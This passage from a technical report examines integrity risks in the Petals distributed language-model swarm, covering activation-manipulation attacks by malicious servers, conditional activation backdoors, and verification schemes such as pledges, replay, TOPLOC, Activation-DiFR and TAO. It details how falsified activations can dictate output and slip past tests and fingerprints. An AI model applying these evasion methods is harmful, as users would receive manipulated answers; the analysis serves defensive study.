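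A smaller change could keep most of the user's question and shift the answer in one direction. To choose such a change, the operator has to predict its effect on the output of the remaining blocks. The public weights make that possible, but the first server in the ten-server example would need the other 63 blocks besides its own seven. At one byte per parameter, those 63 blocks take up about 155 GB. The operator also has to finish the calculation before the client times out. The prediction won't be exact, because honest servers compress the vectors they exchange and their GPUs round slightly differently.

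An operator who cheats to save work will skip blocks or round more coarsely, and won't buy enough hardware to run the whole model. One who wants to influence a particular person's output may be willing to buy that hardware. This operator would benefit from an early position, because the first server can read the prompt most easily and one false response to the prompt stays in the later servers' caches for the whole session.

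### How much text a few altered vectors can control

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much of a model's output someone can dictate by altering its activations. The experiments used open models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Fort altered the vectors immediately after the embedding step. In Petals, these vectors pass from the client to the first server's blocks, so a malicious first server could change them.

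Each trial started with a context and a target, both made of random tokens, so the model was unlikely to generate the target without interference. Fort searched for a change to the vectors of the first few context tokens that would make the model continue with the target. A trial succeeded if the model generated the entire target while always taking the most probable token.

Short targets succeeded almost every time and very long ones failed. For each number $a$ of altered token vectors, Fort estimated the target length at which half the trials succeeded, $t_{\max}$, and found that the two rose in proportion:

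$$t_{\max} = \kappa a.$$

The constant $\kappa$ is the number of output tokens that one altered vector can dictate. It varied between models.

| Model | Parameters | Numbers per vector | Output tokens dictated per altered vector ($\kappa$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 33 million | 768 | 27 |
| Pythia | 70 million | 512 | 24 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 768 | 36 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 1,024 | 70 |
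| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 43 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 119 to 128 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 105 |

The range for the 1.4-billion-parameter model comes from varying the strength of the change in two ways. Altering one token's vector in this model was enough to dictate well over a hundred other tokens.

Fort's explanation is geometric. A vector contains far more information than the choice of one token, so someone who controls the vector has many ways to adjust the output. If each output token takes a roughly fixed number of vector entries to control, $\kappa$ should rise in proportion to the vector's length. The Pythia models needed between about 15 and 24 entries per output token, which fits the idea fairly well. Phi-1 needed 48, so the ratio varies between models. At the Pythia ratio, one altered vector in BLOOM would control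 between 600 and 1,000 tokens. This figure is little more than a guess, because BLOOM is more than sixty times the size of the largest model in the table, and the largest Pythia model already had a lower $\kappa$ than the next largest.

Two restrictions reduced the control in a predictable way. If the change could use only a fraction $f$ of each vector's entries, or if the same change had to work for $n$ different contexts with a different target for each, the formula became

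$$t_{\max}=\kappa f\,\frac{a}{n}.$$

With $\kappa=128$, an operator who alters half the entries of one vector and needs the same change to work for two contexts would be able to dictate about 32 tokens. An operator who must prepare a change without knowing the exact prompt therefore has less control than one who can fit the change to a known prompt.

An altered vector can also control text far after it. In the smallest Pythia model, Fort placed more and more unaltered tokens between the altered vector and the start of the target. Separations of up to 100 tokens made no visible difference. Beyond that, the effect declined slowly, and at 2,000 tokens, almost the longest text the model can handle, one altered vector still determined about eight tokens. The vector could affect the target only through attention in the later layers, which is also how a false vector in a Petals session affects tokens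 long after it.

Fort also compared altering activations with editing only the prompt. In the same small model, an attacker had to replace about eight input tokens to dictate one output token, while one altered vector dictated 24. Per position, changing the activations therefore dictated nearly 200 times as many output tokens as changing the prompt. A malicious server can alter activations, which an ordinary chatbot user can't do.

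Several features of the experiments make the control look easier than it would be in a swarm. Fort placed no limit on the size of the change, so some of the altered vectors may have been quite unlike ordinary ones. The models were small, and each ran on a single GPU with no compression between stages. The method also adjusted each change 300 times, running forward and backward through the whole model each time. An honest server with a tenth of the model processes a prompt once, so fitting a change to one prompt would take roughly several thousand times as much computation as serving it honestly. The tests were harder than a real case in one respect, because they targeted random tokens. An operator would usually want a plausible sentence, and the model would already tend to generate something similar.

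### Evidence from models divided among servers

Fort altered activations deeper in the model only in exploratory tests. Shi and colleagues did so systematically in a simulation of Petals' arrangement, with a client at both ends and the blocks divided among five servers. They tested three open models with 27 to 31 billion parameters. A single malicious server in any of the five positions reduced accuracy on 30 school mathematics problems from over 90% to under 7%.

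Most of the answers were wrong because the model stopped writing almost immediately. Ending a reply takes only one token, so it is much easier than making the model write a convincing false answer. The result is therefore strong evidence that a server in the middle of a chain can ruin a reply even when all the blocks after it are honest, but weaker evidence that such a server could control the content. The changes were as small as the random ones that had barely affected the scores, so the direction of an error can matter far more than its size. This makes it difficult to set a tolerance for checks.

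*ActivationBackdoor* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies changes that depend on the request. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Attackers usually train one into a model's weights, but here the weights stay the same and a participant alters the activations during use. Shi and colleagues describe the method as conditional activation steering, in which the participant shifts the activations in a chosen direction when the condition holds. They note as limitations that the method did not explicitly try to keep its changes small, and that Su and colleagues tested it mainly against a detector of statistically unusual activations, not against a check of whether the server had computed correctly.

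Changes of this kind would make a user's tests much less useful. A user who tries a chain with a few ordinary questions might get only correct answers, because none of the questions meets the condition that triggers the changes. Such tests are more likely to catch careless cheating, since a server that skips its blocks does so for every request. *Integrity of peer-to-peer distributed LLM inference under malicious nodes* (Cihangiroglu and Nocera, 2026) also deals with dishonest participants, and Shi and colleagues cite it among earlier attempts to identify the machine at fault.

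Neither Fort nor Shi and colleagues tested the public Petals swarm. Their results show what altered activations can do to a model's output under controlled conditions, but not how often volunteers' servers have returned false results to real users. The real-world test by Borzunov and colleagues measured the swarm's speed and included no malicious servers, so it doesn't show this either.

A user who received falsified text would find it hard to prove. The reply would look like an ordinary language model mistake, and repeating the prompt might give a different reply even if every server were honest. To prove the falsification, the user would need the suspected server's input and output vectors and a correct result to compare them with. The published algorithm returns only the finished text, so the vectors are lost when the session ends unless the user's program saves them separately.

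## The Petals authors' proposal: pledges, hashes and rewards for finding errors

In the 2022 paper that introduced Petals, Borzunov and colleagues outlined a way to collect evidence of false results and to make the server's operator pay for them. The outline is two paragraphs long and leaves open many details that a working version would need. It relies on the points that the developers had proposed as a reward for running servers. The scheme has four steps:

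1. A server's operator deposits some points as a **pledge** that its outputs are correct. Pledges are voluntary, and a server with one may charge more for its work.
2. For each request, the server announces a cryptographic hash of the input and output tensors (the arrays of numbers it received and returned).
3. Anyone who has the input can run the same blocks on it and check the result against the hash.
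4. If the results don't match and a trusted third party confirms this, the person who found the error can claim the pledge.

The finder might be a client who suspects a wrong output, or a "bounty hunter" who sends requests to many servers in the hope of catching one cheating. Borzunov and colleagues acknowledged that users could still receive wrong outputs, but argued that the scheme would penalize cheating and give people a reason to expose it quickly.

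An early introductory page from the Petals developers, *Easy way to run 100B+ language models without high-end GPUs*, called the planned rewards "bloom points". People would be able to spend them on higher priority or "increased security guarantees". The page does not define these guarantees, but spending extra points to use servers with a pledge would fit the description.

### What the hash proves

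With a cryptographic hash, the same data always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same one. Suppose a server receives $x$, returns $y$ and announces

$$d = H(x, y).$$

The operator can't later claim that the server returned something else, because in practice no other output would produce $d$. But like the checksum comparison, the hash doesn't show that $y$ is correct. A checker tests this by computing $y' = M_i(x)$ and comparing $H(x, y')$ with $d$. In the earlier toy example, the second server received 12 and returned 12 instead of 14.4, so it would announce $H(12, 12)$, while a checker would get $H(12, 14.4)$.

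The client also has to hash the vectors it sent and received, and reject the result if the announced hash is different. Otherwise, an operator who wants to influence the text could send a false vector and announce the hash of the correct one. Anyone who later replayed the computation would then get a matching hash and find no error.

Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash alone doesn't show who announced it. A client could make up a false output, hash it and accuse an honest server of sending it. Servers would have to sign each announcement with a private key tied to their pledge to prevent this. The signed message would also have to identify the request, the blocks, the copy of the weights and any adapter. The copy matters because an honest server with a slightly different copy of Llama would fail a replay and could lose its pledge.

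Text generation adds a complication because of the attention cache. To repeat the step for the 200th token, a checker also needs the inputs for the first 199. The server could cover this history by including the previous hash in each new one:

$$d_t = H(d_{t-1}, x_t, y_t).$$

A signature on $d_{200}$ then commits the server to the whole session up to that point. If the client uses beam search, the history must also include its instructions for rearranging the caches. In an example from the 2023 paper by Borzunov and colleagues, the client sends the list 2, 2, 1, 3, 2, and the server builds the new first, second and fifth continuations from the old second one, the new third from the old first, and the new fourth from the old third. A checker without this list would rebuild the wrong caches and wrongly accuse an honest server.

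Even with all this information, the checker's arithmetic has to match the server's to the last bit, because any rounding difference changes the hash.

### When a pledge makes cheating unprofitable

Let $c$ be the value, in points, of the work that an operator saves with one false result. Let $V$ be anything else they gain from it, $P$ the pledge, and $q$ the probability that someone finds the false result and successfully claims the pledge. Each false result brings in $c + V$ and costs $qP$ on average, so cheating doesn't pay if

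$$qP > c + V.$$

An operator who only wants to save work has no outside gain, so $V = 0$. If $c = 1$ and $P = 1{,}000$, then $q$ must exceed 0.1%. Checking slightly more than one result in a thousand would be enough if every check of a false result led to a successful claim.

The numbers are much less favourable when the operator wants to influence someone's output:

| Outside gain $V$ | Total gain $c + V$ | $q$ must exceed, if $P$ = 1,000 | $P$ must exceed, if $q$ = 0.1% |
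|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 99 | 100 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 499 | 500 | 50% | 500,000 |
| 4,999 | 5,000 | Impossible | 5,000,000 |

In the last row, the operator profits even if someone catches every false result. Whoever sets the size of the pledge can estimate $c$ from the price of computing but cannot know $V$. One false vector can change the meaning of a whole reply, so an operator may also get the entire outside gain from a single false result.

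Operators who only want to save work will cheat many times. If they cheat on every request, it takes $1/q$ results on average until someone catches one. If they lose the pledge at that moment, the condition is the same as before. But a claim takes time to settle. If the server can return another $D$ false results while the third party examines the claim, the pledge has to satisfy

$$P > (c + V)\left(\frac{1}{q} + D\right).$$

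With $c = 1$, $V = 0$ and $q = 0.2\%$, the operator returns 500 results on average before discovery, so a pledge of 1,000 allows for fewer than 500 more after discovery. In the developers' twelve-server test, which generated 1.24 tokens per second, each server would return 500 results to one client in less than seven minutes. The third party would have to decide within that time or suspend the server as soon as someone files a claim. Immediate suspension would let anyone take an honest server offline with a baseless claim.

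Giving the whole pledge to the finder also creates a loophole. A cheating operator knows about each false result before anyone else, so they could cheat for a while, report their own server under another name, collect the pledge, and deposit it again for a new server. The system could prevent this by destroying part of every forfeited pledge. If the finder received half, an operator who reported their own server would still lose 500 of the 1,000 points.

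A smaller reward would also attract fewer bounty hunters. Suppose a test costs a hunter two points, one for the server's work and one for recomputing the result. Hunting is then profitable only if more than 0.2% of the tested results are false with a reward of 1,000 points, or more than 0.4% with a reward of 500. If pledges make cheating rarer than this, hunters lose points and stop testing, which makes cheating safer again. Rewards for finding errors therefore can't pay for continued checks of a swarm in which nearly everyone is honest.

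Honest operators can also lose their pledge because of a faulty GPU or a mistaken ruling. If this happened once in 10,000 results, a pledge of 1,000 points would cost an honest operator an average of 0.1 points per result, which the higher price could cover. A pledge of 10,000 points would deter cheating for larger outside gains, but it would raise the average loss to 1 point per result, equal to the cost of the work itself in this example.

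Pledges would be most useful against someone who starts many fake servers, because pledging 1,000 points for each of a hundred servers takes 100,000 points. The protection depends on how hard points are to earn. If servers without a pledge can earn points for false results, their operator can pledge those points on other servers. Since pledges are voluntary, they protect only clients that refuse to use servers without one.

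### Replaying real requests and sending tests

The same number of checks can give very different values of $q$, depending on which requests people check. A client can replay requests from its own work. A bounty hunter usually has no access to other people's inputs, so they make up requests and compare the replies with results they computed themselves.

For a server that skips its blocks on every request, the difference doesn't matter, because either method exposes it at the first attempt. Tests become much less reliable when a server falsifies only some requests. If a fraction $g$ of requests triggers a false result and tests trigger it as often as ordinary requests do, the chance that $m$ tests catch the server at least once is

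$$1 - (1-g)^m.$$

| Share of requests falsified | Chance that 1,000 tests catch it |
|---|---|
| 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 10% |
| 0.001% | 1% |

A targeted change could be harder to find than the last row suggests. If an operator falsifies replies only when the prompt contains a certain company's name, tests without that name won't detect the change, however many there are.

Replaying real requests works no matter how rare the trigger is. If clients choose 1% of their sessions at random and replay them in full, each false result has a 1% chance of being discovered. Replaying whole sessions makes sense because repeating a late step requires processing the earlier inputs anyway. Clients should choose at random only after the server has answered, so that the operator can't know in advance which sessions they will check.

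A 1% average across the swarm doesn't protect everyone equally, though. Someone who runs a client in a free online notebook is unlikely to replay anything. If an operator can recognise such users and falsifies only their results, $q$ for those results is close to zero.

Operators also have a reason to look for signs that a request is a test. The operator of the first server in a chain can read the prompt and check whether it resembles what people normally ask. Later servers receive activations, and random numbers would be easy to spot, so a tester has to run ordinary text through all the preceding blocks to produce realistic inputs. A requester who contacts one server at a time and never generates more than a few tokens would also stand out from ordinary users.

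### Costs, privacy and disputes

A replay takes about as much arithmetic as the original work but much less time, because the checker already has all the inputs and can process them together. In the test with fourteen real servers, Borzunov and colleagues measured 32.6 tokens per second when the swarm processed a 128-token text in one pass, about 39 times the speed of text generation. Checking 0.1% of sessions would add about 0.1% to the swarm's computation. If the outside gain is so large that clients must check half of all sessions, the replays would add about 50%.

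A client that wants to do its own replays also needs the weights. For a server holding seven BLOOM blocks, these take up about 17 GB at one byte per parameter. Downloading them would take about an hour and a half at 25 Mbit/s, the connection speed that Borzunov and colleagues recommended for clients in 2022. The client also has to keep the vectors after the session. For a text of 2,048 tokens, the inputs to one BLOOM server take up 59 MB at two bytes per number. A client without enough memory for all seven blocks could process them one at a time. It could also ask another server with the same blocks to do the replay, but there may not be one, and the client would have to trust another stranger.

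To claim a pledge, a client has to show the third party the disputed input. Since activations reveal most of a prompt, this comes close to handing over the prompt. Someone who suspects that a server falsified an answer about their illness would have to reveal the question to prove it. Bounty hunters avoid this problem because they write their own prompts.

Public hashes could also leak information about prompts. The first server's input consists of the prompt's embeddings. If the server's arithmetic were exactly reproducible, an outsider could guess a short prompt, run the server's blocks on its embeddings and check whether the hash matched. The client and server could prevent this by including a secret random number in the hash and revealing it only in a dispute.

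The proposal does not specify who the trusted third party would be. That party would need the model's weights, hardware to run any disputed blocks, and the power to take points away from operators. The developers would be the obvious choice, though a university laboratory could also do it. A vote among ordinary servers would need fewer resources, but one person with many fake servers could win it. A trusted third party would control everyone's deposits in an otherwise decentralised system. It would also have to stay available for as long as people used the swarm, and the developers have largely stopped working on the software.

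Signed announcements would protect honest servers against invented outputs, but not against mistaken claims. The third party might have to rerun a long session for every client who disliked an answer. A fee for failed claims would reduce frivolous claims, but it would also discourage clients with reasonable suspicions, because a false result often looks like one of the model's own mistakes.

### The 2023 version

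In Appendix H of the 2023 paper, Borzunov and colleagues proposed a different system, in which the developers would run a few "validator" machines instead of using pledges, announced hashes and bounty hunters. The validators would regularly visit all the servers and issue points to their owners. They could also send random requests of different types, ban servers that responded incorrectly, and possibly revoke their rewards.

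This version avoids several problems with the earlier one. Validators use their own inputs, so users don't have to reveal their prompts. Nobody can recover a pledge by reporting their own server, since there is no pledge to claim. The checks don't have to find enough errors to pay for themselves, although someone still has to pay for the validators' hardware. Participants would have to trust whoever runs the validators, as they would have had to trust the third party.

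However, validators check only the answers to their own test requests, so an operator who falsifies answers to rare requests can usually pass. Borzunov and colleagues recognised part of this problem and wrote that validators' requests should be hard to tell apart from those of ordinary users. This would stop an operator from answering only the validators honestly, but it wouldn't help if the validators' requests never contain whatever triggers the false answers.

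The penalty is also weaker for some operators. A pledge puts an operator's points at stake before the server handles its first request, but under the 2023 proposal, operators can lose only the points they have earned and not yet spent, plus whatever they must spend to return after a ban. If those unspent points total $R$ and returning is free, the condition for deterrence becomes $qR > c + V$. A new server has $R = 0$, so the loss of rewards doesn't deter its operator.

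Appendix H also suggests that clients protect themselves by sending their data through several chains with no servers in common and comparing the outputs. Unlike validators' tests, this checks the user's real requests. The client would have to compare the final vectors or scores before picking each token, then send the same token through every chain. If each chain picked its own tokens at random, the texts would soon differ even if all the servers were honest.

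Running two chains takes about twice as much computation, and the client has to wait for the slower one. Twice as many strangers also handle the prompt. If 5% of servers are malicious and the client picks servers at random, the chance that both chains contain a malicious one is about 2% with three servers per chain and 26% with fourteen. Even then, the client would notice a difference unless the malicious servers coordinated their false outputs. With only two chains, it couldn't tell which output was wrong, and adding a third would take about three times as much computation as a single chain. Every block must also be on at least two servers, which may not be the case in a small swarm.

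### What the developers released

The developers don't appear to have released a working system of points, pledges or announced hashes. In 2022, Borzunov and colleagues wrote that they had left incentives out of the demonstration and might add them once Petals had an active user base. The early introductory page also described bloom points as unfinished.

The Petals code did contain something related to points. According to one entry in the commit notes, a developer moved the "client-side points strategy" into the part of the program that chooses servers. The entry contains no explanation of what the strategy did. Code that lets a client offer points would not by itself allow anyone to earn them, let alone deposit or lose them.

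In their 2023 paper, published the same year as the last packaged version of the software, Borzunov and colleagues still described rewards and validators as possible additions. In their pseudocode for text generation, the server returns its output vectors without a hash or signature. The developers could have added such features to the repository later, but a pledge can deter operators only if they know about it, and the public pages describe a volunteer system. On the Petals download page, the developers ask people to share their GPUs because the project relies on them. On an introductory page written after they added Llama 3.1, they offer to thank anyone who hosts at least ten blocks by showing their name or a link on the swarm's monitoring page.

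## Checking a server's output when honest machines disagree

Under the pledge scheme, any difference between two results would count as cheating. Honest volunteers would soon lose their points, because two GPUs that run the same blocks on the same input usually return slightly different numbers. A client can compare results approximately instead, but it must choose how large a difference to accept, and a malicious server can alter its results by up to that amount without being caught.

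### Why honest GPUs return different numbers

Neural networks mostly use floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. Each number has a mantissa (its leading digits) and an exponent (its order of magnitude). The computer rounds every result to a number it can store, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total.

Language models often use a number format called bf16, which keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can store only even numbers. Suppose two GPUs add 256, 1 and 1, rounding after each step. One adds from left to right. Its first sum, 257, is halfway between two storable numbers and rounds to 256, and adding the last 1 gives 256 again. The other adds the two 1s first and gets 256 + 2 = 258. If both then subtract 256, one gets 0 and the other gets 2. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and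 colleagues (2025) attribute most of the errors in bf16 language models to cancellations of this kind, which remove the large numbers and leave the rounding error.

Each number in a block's output comes from sums of thousands of products. GPUs split these sums into parts that they compute in parallel. The split depends on the GPU model, the software version and the number of GPUs sharing the work, and it can also depend on how many other requests the server is processing. In Petals, servers also compress the vectors they exchange, so a tiny difference in a sum can push a number to a different rounded value. A server that stores its weights at one byte per parameter will differ further from one that uses two.

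*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same software answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and produced 80 different texts. In the paper's own experiments, a provider and a checker used the same random seed, and the checker worked through the provider's text token by token. The two picked the same token more than 98% of the time.

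The internal numbers differ more often than the tokens. Ong and colleagues had Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answer 2,000 prompts and later recomputed its last hidden vector at the 2,048th token. About 8.5% of the numbers had a different exponent the second time, compared with 0.5% of the 128 largest numbers in each vector.

Operators can avoid these differences with programs that always add in the same order. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this works as long as the model, software and device are the same. The volunteers in the real-world Petals test had five types of GPU, so a swarm that required identical devices would have to turn most of them away.

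### Comparing results within a tolerance

A checker can't use exact hashes to tell whether two honest results agree, so it has to measure how far the server's vector is from a recomputed one.

Let $y$ be the server's output and $y'$ the checker's. One common measure is the length of the difference relative to the length of the checker's vector:

$$d(y,y')=\frac{\lVert y-y'\rVert}{\lVert y'\rVert}.$$

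The checker accepts the result if $d$ is no larger than a tolerance $\tau$. For example, if $y'=(3, 4)$ and $y=(3.03, 4.04)$, the difference has length 0.05 and $y'$ has length 5, so $d$ is 1%. To choose $\tau$, someone runs the same blocks on several kinds of honest machine, records the differences, and sets $\tau$ above nearly all of them.

A check that accepts nearly all honest vectors can still raise many false alarms. Suppose it wrongly rejects one honest vector in 10,000. A session of 500 tokens on ten servers produces 5,000 vectors, so a client that checks each one separately has a 39% chance of accusing at least one honest server. Averaging the differences over many tokens makes false alarms rarer, but it can also hide a single false vector. If 499 vectors differ by 1% and one differs by 50%, the average is still only 1.1%. Because one false vector can change the meaning of a reply,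 a client should check the largest difference as well as the average. Karvonen and colleagues also recommend monitoring several statistics, since an average can miss rare faults.

### Replaying a session on a second server

A Petals client can start a replay from the vectors it records for fault recovery. To check server $i$:

1. The client sends the recorded inputs of server $i$ to a second server that holds the same blocks.
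2. The second server runs its blocks over all the token positions in one pass and returns the outputs.
3. The client compares them with the original outputs, which it has on record as the inputs of server $i+1$.

The published algorithm records every server's outputs except the last server's, which it uses to pick tokens. The client would have to start saving those too. A client can replay a fine-tuning step in much the same way, but it also has to compare gradients.

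During fault recovery, a replacement server returns outputs for all the recorded inputs. In the pseudocode that Borzunov and colleagues published, the client discards these outputs unless another replacement server needs them as input. The client could check them against the departed server's outputs with almost no extra work.

A replay has to start from the input the suspected server received. In the earlier toy example, the client sends 10 and three servers should each add 20% to their input, but the second server returns its input unchanged.

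| Server | Input received | Output returned | Replay of the same input | Output in a separate honest chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 12 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 17.28 |

The replay shows a difference only at server 2. The separate chain shows a difference of 2.4 at server 2 and 2.88 at server 3, although server 3 did nothing wrong. With a tolerance of 2.5, a client that relied on the separate chain would detect an error but attribute it to server 3 and accept the dishonest output from server 2.

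If servers pass vectors directly to each other, the client also needs matching checksums before it can rely on its record.

### What replay costs

The audit rate determines the extra computation, but data transfer is a bigger problem for a home user. To replay every stage of a ten-server BLOOM chain for a 2,048-token text, a client has to upload 587 MB, which takes about three minutes at 25 Mbit/s.

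| Share of sessions audited | Extra computation | Average upload per session | Chance of auditing one particular session | Chance of auditing at least one of 50 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 6 MB | 1% | 39% |
| 10% | 10% | 59 MB | 10% | Over 99% |
| 100% | 100% | 587 MB | 100% | 100% |

An audit rate of 1% is enough to catch a server that skips its blocks in every session, if enough clients take part. Someone who has to rely on one particular answer would need a rate of 100%, and the replay would have to finish before they act on the answer.

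The client can check each token before showing it by running every stage on two servers throughout the session. This takes about as much computation as running two complete chains, but both servers at a stage receive the same input, so the client can trace any difference between their outputs to that stage.

A client that can accept 10% overhead could also replay one randomly chosen stage out of ten in every session. A single malicious server would then have a 10% chance of being checked in each session, the same as if the client replayed the whole chain in one session out of ten, but the uploads would be smaller and more regular.

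Replay also exposes the prompt to another stranger, and it can fail if the second server belongs to the same operator as the first. If 5% of servers are malicious, all cooperate, and the client picks the second server at random, about 5% of false results will pass even if the client audits every result.

### When two servers disagree

If servers A and B return clearly different outputs for the same input, the client doesn't yet know which one is wrong. B might have a faulty GPU or a slightly different copy of the weights, or its operator might be trying to discredit A. The client should stop relying on the text from the first disputed token onwards and send the same input to a third server, C.

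If C agrees with A, B is probably at fault, and if C agrees with B, A probably is. If 5% of servers are malicious and the client picks C at random, the chance that C is an accomplice of the dishonest server is about 5%. One operator who runs many fake servers can make that chance much higher for a particular block. If all three outputs differ, the tolerance may be too strict, or the servers may have loaded different copies of the model. The client then knows there is a problem but can't tell which server, if any, is at fault, so it shouldn't treat any of the three as proven malicious.

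To settle the question without trusting C, the client can download the weights of the disputed blocks and run them itself. In a clear case, its result will be close to one server's output and far from the other's, so it doesn't need an exact match.

### TOPLOC: comparing the largest values

Sending whole vectors back and forth is expensive, so several methods compare short fingerprints instead. Unlike an ordinary hash, these fingerprints change only slightly when the vector changes slightly. Ong and colleagues designed TOPLOC for a provider that runs the whole model on its own machines. It works in four steps:

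1. Once every 32 new tokens, the provider finds the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden activations and notes their positions.
2. It constructs a polynomial that passes through these 128 points and sends the coefficients to a checker. The calculation uses whole numbers, so the polynomial adds no rounding errors of its own.
3. The checker runs the entire model over the prompt and the finished text in one pass. It finds its own 128 largest values and enters their positions into the polynomial. If a position was also on the provider's list, the polynomial returns the provider's value. Otherwise, it returns an unrelated number.
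4. The checker compares the two sets of values. It accepts the result if no more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the mantissas are close enough where the exponents match.

The fingerprint takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 KB for the full vectors of Llama 3.1 8B.

The limit of 38 comes from measurements on honest machines, where at most 20 exponents differed between setups with different GPUs and at most 28 between versions of the attention program. At least 67 differed when the provider secretly added a short instruction to praise tacos, and nearly all differed when it used a different model. Ong and colleagues therefore had no false alarms and no missed cases in these tests. They found a much smaller margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation, and Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's fixed threshold fails to detect minor changes such as coarser rounding.

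*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a real training project that used TOPLOC to check text generated by untrusted machines. Validators could check the text up to 100 times as fast as the machines produced it. They could save more time by checking only random batches, since the operators didn't know which batches would be checked and faced a penalty for invalid ones.

A Petals client can't use the published version, because the checker has to run the whole model. The client also can't tell from a fingerprint of the final activations which server caused an error. Both problems could be solved by taking a fingerprint at the end of each stage and having a second server with the same blocks recompute it from the client's recorded inputs. For a session of 2,048 tokens, the second server would send back 17 KB per stage instead of 59 MB. Someone would first have to measure how much honest machines differ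 at every stage, because the limit of 38 applies to the last layer.

Because the fingerprint includes only the 128 largest numbers in a BLOOM vector, a server could change any of the other 14,208 without changing the fingerprint, as long as none grew large enough to join the list. This weakness matters more for deliberate manipulation than for shortcuts that save computation. The client already receives the server's full vector, so it could avoid the problem by asking the second server for the full vector too, at least for a few random tokens.

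### Activation-DiFR: comparing random projections

Karvonen and colleagues avoid singling out the largest values. In Activation-DiFR, the provider and the checker use a shared random seed to create the same matrix $P$, which turns a long vector into a few numbers. The provider computes its activation vector $a$ and sends $f=Pa$. The checker runs the model on the same text, gets its own vector $\hat a$, and calculates

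$$\lVert Pa-P\hat a\rVert.$$

Random projections roughly preserve distances, so this number tends to be small when the two vectors are close and large when they are far apart. As a toy example, let $P$ have the single row $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$, and let the correct vector be $(4,2,1,3)$, whose fingerprint is 0. If a server returns $(4,2,3,3)$, the fingerprint becomes 1 and the checker notices. If it returns $(6,4,1,3)$, the two changes cancel and the fingerprint is still 0.

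A server that has $P$ in advance can therefore look for changes that the fingerprint doesn't show. In Petals, the client can prevent this because it already has the server's full vector. After the server has answered, the client can pick a random seed for $P$ and send it only to the second server.

When a provider had rounded the weights to four bits, Activation-DiFR detected it almost perfectly from two tokens in the best cases, and from about four in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model whose honest runs varied more. Detecting a coarser attention cache in the same model took up to 16 to 20 tokens. In the hardest comparison, where the provider and the checker used different GPUs, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token, while TOPLOC needed 32 for similar accuracy.

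These results are encouraging for catching operators who want to save work, because such an operator would have to run the correct model to produce the right fingerprint. The tests provide much less evidence about whether fingerprints would catch an operator who runs the correct blocks and then adds a small, carefully chosen change.

As published, Activation-DiFR has the same hardware problem as TOPLOC, because the checker has to run the whole model. The same stage-by-stage solution applies. With either method, a provider could write any text it liked, run the correct model over it, and send valid fingerprints, because the fingerprints show only that the activations fit the text. This weakness matters less in Petals, where the client picks the tokens itself, so servers can't substitute a finished text.

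### TAO: narrowing a dispute to one operation

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) accepts each result unless someone challenges it. If someone does, it searches for the exact step of the model's program, such as a matrix multiplication, that went wrong.

1. Before anyone uses the model, its owner publishes hashes of the weights and of the list of operations. The owner also publishes a tolerance for each operation, three times the largest difference measured between several types of GPU.
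2. A provider runs the model and publishes a hash of the input and output. The result becomes final if nobody objects within a set time.
3. A challenger who has rerun the model and found too large a difference can open a dispute. The provider divides the computation into parts and commits to the data that enters and leaves each one. The challenger picks the first part whose output is outside the tolerance. They divide that part again, and continue until only one operation is left.
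4. If the provider's output is further from a recomputed one than any rounding could explain, the provider loses. If it is within this worst-case limit, a small committee repeats the operation and votes using the stricter measured tolerance.

When each round split the disputed computation into two parts, a dispute took 11 to 13 rounds for the four tested models. During the dispute, the challenger did between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much arithmetic as running the model once. When nobody disputed a result, there was almost no slowdown (0.3% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B).

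Yao and colleagues also tried to change the model's prediction without exceeding the limits. No attempt succeeded against the measured tolerances, even when these were tripled, and 1,000 honest runs produced no false alarms. When only the worst-case limit applied, up to 2.4% of attempts succeeded on Qwen3-8B. Worst-case limits for Transformers are 100 to 1,000 times wider than the differences honest machines produce.

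TAO assumes that challengers have hardware comparable to the provider's, so an ordinary Petals client could not be one. But its search suits Petals, because the client already has the vectors between servers and can begin with the seven blocks of one suspected server. Suppose A and B both report their vectors after each block, and they first disagree after the fourth. They agree on that block's input, so the client only has to run the fourth block to see who is right. This reduces the download from 17 GB to about 2.5 GB, which takes 13 minutes at 25 Mbit/s. Petals servers would need new code to report these vectors and commit to them.

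### Checks that don't rerun the model

SVIP replaces the second run with a small trained model. According to Ong and colleagues, whose TOPLOC competes with SVIP, this model learns how the final activations relate to the input and checks whether a provider's activations fit. One check takes 5.6 milliseconds, which would suit a weak client, but the method wrongly rejected 3% of honest results and missed 4.4% of false ones. A trusted party must train and regularly retrain the small model, and a provider might learn the client's secret by posing as a client. Because SVIP checks only the final activations, a Petals client also couldn't use it to identify the server at fault.

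*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for clients without a GPU. The server computes a short cryptographic commitment to all its activations, which prevents it from changing them later. The client then asks about selected layers, and the server sends proofs for the client to check. For LLaMA 2, Baser and colleagues report that this adds 0.97% to the server's time and that the client's checks take 0.12% of the time of a normal run. The commitment proves that the server hasn't replaced a value since it committed, but not that the value came from the right model. Protection against wrong outputs is statistical and depends on which layers the client asks about. The method also needs a trusted party to set it up, and it would need changes to work with a separate operator for each stage.

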